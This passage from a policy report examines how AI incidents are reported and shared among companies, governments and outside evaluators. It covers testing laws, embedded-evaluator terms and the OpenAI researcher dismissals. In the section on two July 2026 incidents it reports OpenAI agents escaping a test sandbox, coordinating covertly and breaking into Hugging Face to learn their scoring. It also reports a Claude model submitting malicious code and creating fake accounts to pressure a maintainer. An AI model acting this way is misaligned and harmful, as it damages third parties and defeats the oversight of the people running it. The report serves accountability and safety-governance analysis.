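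American aviation has dealt with a similar problem since the 1970s. Pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a programme run by NASA get some protection from penalties, and the regulator agrees not to use their reports against them. The United States could promise China something like this for AI alerts, with exceptions for deliberate attacks. The promise would be awkward to defend in Congress, and China would have to believe it. But a written rule on how each side may use a warning would directly address the fear that it will be used against the sender, and could bind officials who had never met the people sending it.

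Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December, with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce among the issues still unresolved.

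## Exchanges between AI companies and governments

A government usually has to learn of an AI incident from the company whose model caused it before it can warn a rival government. Companies already tell government testers a good deal about their models, mostly under agreements they could legally leave.

### Testing before release

Before releasing a major model, a company may let the UK AI Security Institute or the American CAISI test a near-final version, often with some safeguards switched off so that the testers can see what the model can do. The testers check, for example, how much it would help somebody break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, and they report their findings to the company. Neither institute can block a release, so the company decides how to respond.

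At the Bletchley Park summit, companies promised governments access to models before release, but for months little came of it. Politico reported in April 2024 that only Google DeepMind had allowed anything close to it, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before release "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Two months later Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. The American institute did not announce its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI until August, so they cannot explain the British test, though they may have made access harder to withdraw quietly. The British government's memoranda with the two companies, signed in 2025, are explicitly not legally binding.

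The testers' access still depends on the company. When the British institute tested four models in late 2025, it could read the full reasoning of Anthropic's three models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that three private groups, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, had also tested its o3 model alongside the two governments' institutes.

Working contacts are probably most useful after testers find a problem. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session. OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day, though no law required it to act that fast. But software companies also fix serious flaws quickly when strangers report them, so the relationship may not have saved much time.

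Some of these contacts exist because people have worked on both sides. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, became the American institute's head of AI safety in 2024. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, joined Anthropic soon after leaving. Rishi Sunak, who hosted the Bletchley summit as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, and the committee that vetted former ministers' jobs told him not to lobby the government for two years after leaving office. These moves give each side people who understand the other, but people repeatedly have to rebuild the contacts. In April 2026 Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that CAISI was about to get another new director, Chris Fall.

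Companies also exchange information with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined a year later. In March 2025 the Forum announced that all its members had signed an agreement to share information about exploitable flaws, threats and worrying capabilities. A written agreement helps because rivals that exchange information privately risk breaking competition law, and engineers need to know that their employer allows them to warn another company. Members can still choose not to send warnings, though, and outsiders cannot see how many they exchange. xAI and the leading Chinese developers did not sign the agreement.

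### What companies must report

California and the European Union now require AI companies to report some incidents. California's law SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a reportable "critical safety incident" narrowly. Losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts only if someone is killed or injured as a result. A model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls can count without any injury, but only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the behavior and in a way that shows the risk of a catastrophe has materially increased. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but the emergency office that receives them must publish an anonymized summary each year from 2027.

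The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". Its code of practice turns this into deadlines:

| Type of incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

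Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but the duty in the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Under the Act's timetable, the AI Office could fine companies from 2 August 2026.

Under both sets of rules, the report goes to a regulator. Neither requires the company to tell the victim, although data breach laws sometimes do, and neither gives independent investigators a right to see the evidence.

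### Two incidents in July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI disclosed the break-in that month and brought in METR to investigate (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, Associated Press). In a detailed account published in late August, METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack, mainly, it seems, to learn how the test was scored.

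It is debatable whether California's law required OpenAI to report this. There were no known injuries, so the duty would depend on the clause about deceiving the developer. The agents had got past OpenAI's controls during a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking skill, not to make them deceive OpenAI. It is also uncertain whether the EU's AI Act required a report, since the Act covers models on the EU market and a model still in testing may not count as being on the market.

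Neither law required OpenAI to let METR investigate. It probably did so because it needed someone credible to say what happened. Their earlier work together helps explain why OpenAI chose METR and why the report took only weeks. METR had been testing OpenAI's models for years. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, it had examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, including their raw reasoning. An investigator new to OpenAI would have had to negotiate access and learn the company's systems first.

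The findings reached politicians quickly. On 15 September the science committee of the US House of Representatives met representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, METR and Hugging Face to discuss incidents in which developers had lost control of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The *Los Angeles Times* reported that California sued OpenAI two months later, on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards.

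In the other incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking skills of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. The Californian and European rules apply to developers, so they did not require the institute to report its own accident to anyone.

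In October the institute and Anthropic each published an analysis. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked as often as before. The institute also ran the scenario on newer Claude models, which attacked less often and more frequently said that somebody was testing them. Anthropic pointed out that the test had run with internet access on and cyber safeguards off, but also called its model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

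Both organisations had reasons to keep quiet, because the institute had let a dangerous test reach the internet and the model belonged to Anthropic. They also wanted to keep working together, which could have led them to blame each other less in public or to help each other find out what went wrong. The replays at least suggest that they gave each other some of that help.

Anthropic also searched 481 million transcripts of its models' activity for similar cases. It found four, one of which involved repeated attacks on a real company's website, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Anthropic said it had notified everyone affected. Only Anthropic could have made this search, so outsiders have to trust that it found every case.

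All four cases happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, and The Next Web had earlier linked one vendor to breaches at three laboratories. Unless those breaches happened at once, a prompt warning from the first laboratory could have helped the other two. The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is meant for such warnings, but a laboratory that sends one has to tell its competitors about its own failure.

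### Evaluators inside the companies

The break-in strengthened the case for letting outsiders watch a model while the company is still developing it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a team of outside evaluators "employee-like access", and OpenAI's Sam Altman soon promised the same. Companies also signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

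Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR had begun work. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four groups: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms differ a good deal:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and length | Six people, from October 2026 | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
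| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports, with limits on using what staff say | Transluce controls the report, but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls into agreed categories | OpenAI can request it for confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it, but a board committee gets the full version |

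Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and narrower publication rights than METR. METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest training run of one kind. It will set its own priorities within the agreed access.

Critics noticed the gap between Altman's promise and OpenAI's terms. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complaining that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for this kind of work and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access was not comparable to an employee's.

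Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The Accord was vague enough that OpenAI could plausibly comply with it while doing less than Altman had promised. The written terms of each pilot are more useful because the evaluators could publish them and readers could see the difference.

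OpenAI's pilots end automatically. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. During the pilot, Transluce can take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but OpenAI decides whether to grant any further access. Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR, as *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argued before the terms were public. The ban on vetoes answers part of this objection because Anthropic cannot suppress a report that METR has already written, but it can still decide not to invite METR back. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support such evaluators, including their funding and independence.

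METR's reviews of Anthropic show why the right to publish matters. In May 2026, METR wrote that Anthropic's risk report did not adequately support its conclusion that the company's models posed very little risk of automating research (METR, 2026). METR found, among other things, that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

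Under older terms, Anthropic could have vetoed an entire review published in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the company redacted nothing. For the November assessment, METR had much deeper access, and Anthropic could redact anything that was not public. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping competitors.

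One reason for the contrast is that the October reviewers had read only an internal risk report, so they had few secrets to give away. Evaluators who see more usually have to leave more out of their reports, so readers have to rely more on the evaluators' judgement. METR could at least tell readers that the omitted evidence existed and had influenced its conclusions. It also disagreed with the company in public. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but said the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

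### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, between Altman's promise and the announcement of the pilots, OpenAI said it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

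The three researchers accused OpenAI of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said the company had told him he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had received no further details. In a joint letter, the three wrote that Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems monitorable, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. They feared that the dismissals had made colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

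Both accounts Chan reports could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule while doing what they thought their jobs required, and OpenAI may have enforced that rule more strictly because it disliked what they were saying. To judge between them, an outsider would need to see the messages and the policy, and know whether OpenAI had ignored similar breaches by other staff.

California's law gives some protection to employees who work on the most serious AI risks, but mainly when they report a danger or a violation to the authorities or to the right people inside the company. A private evaluator like METR is neither. So an OpenAI engineer who is unsure what to tell METR has good reason to say less, whichever account of the dismissals is correct.

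The relationship between the two organisations survived, and five weeks after the dismissals OpenAI named METR as one of its embedded assessors. But the new terms leave less room for informal contact between individuals. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's evaluators, they have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. If an approved engineer tells them that a monitoring system was off for a week, they can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

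These rules could protect an employee who speaks through the approved route, since nobody can later claim not to have known about the conversation. They also discourage employees from mentioning things that evaluators had not thought to ask about, the kind of remark Von Arx thinks evaluators need most.

### The price of access

Gyges also objects to friendships between METR's staff and employees of AI companies. METR disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to these employees, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who could not normally audit people they had lived with or dated. Goodfire has a different problem, because the main audience for its assessment is OpenAI's researchers, and OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report cited by Mowshowitz.

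Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom bank regulators place inside large banks. Those examiners have legal powers that METR lacks, but even with those powers they were not always independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. He found that they were often too deferential to the banks and reluctant to speak up.

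Yet good access can be worth some loss of independence. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a serious hidden problem. An outsider free to publish everything finds only a fifth of these problems, and so passes 96 models, of which 16 (about 17%) are dangerous. An embedded evaluator finds four-fifths of them but plays down half of what it finds because it hopes to be invited back. It passes 92 models, of which 12 (13%) are dangerous. Readers are still better off with the embedded evaluator, unless they believe it publishes everything it finds. In that case they would expect only about 5% of the models it passes to be dangerous, and might take risks they would otherwise avoid.

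Companies also choose which outsiders get access. OpenAI reviews and approves the individual Transluce staff who take part, and a university researcher with a better test may never see the unreleased models. In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that companies promise not to sue or ban independent researchers who test their released models in good faith. This would help outsiders even if they had no relationship with the companies, though it would not let them see what happens during training. Ajeya Cotra argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that nobody can develop safety standards by relying on evaluators' private judgement.

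Supporters of close contact reply that rules alone lead companies to comply only on paper. An official at California's emergency office might receive a report that an agent "exceeded its permissions" and not know what to ask next. The safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit met their deadline but scored badly on content. METR noticed the miscounted survey answer because Anthropic had shared unpublished material with people who knew how such surveys go wrong. A regulator with only the public report would probably have missed it.

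A law could combine the two by requiring companies to admit evaluators whom the state chooses and pays. Companies could no longer end the arrangement or reward a favorable report with another invitation. But the state would need evaluators who understand how companies train these models and have never worked for the companies or lived with one of their employees, and there may not be many in such a small field.
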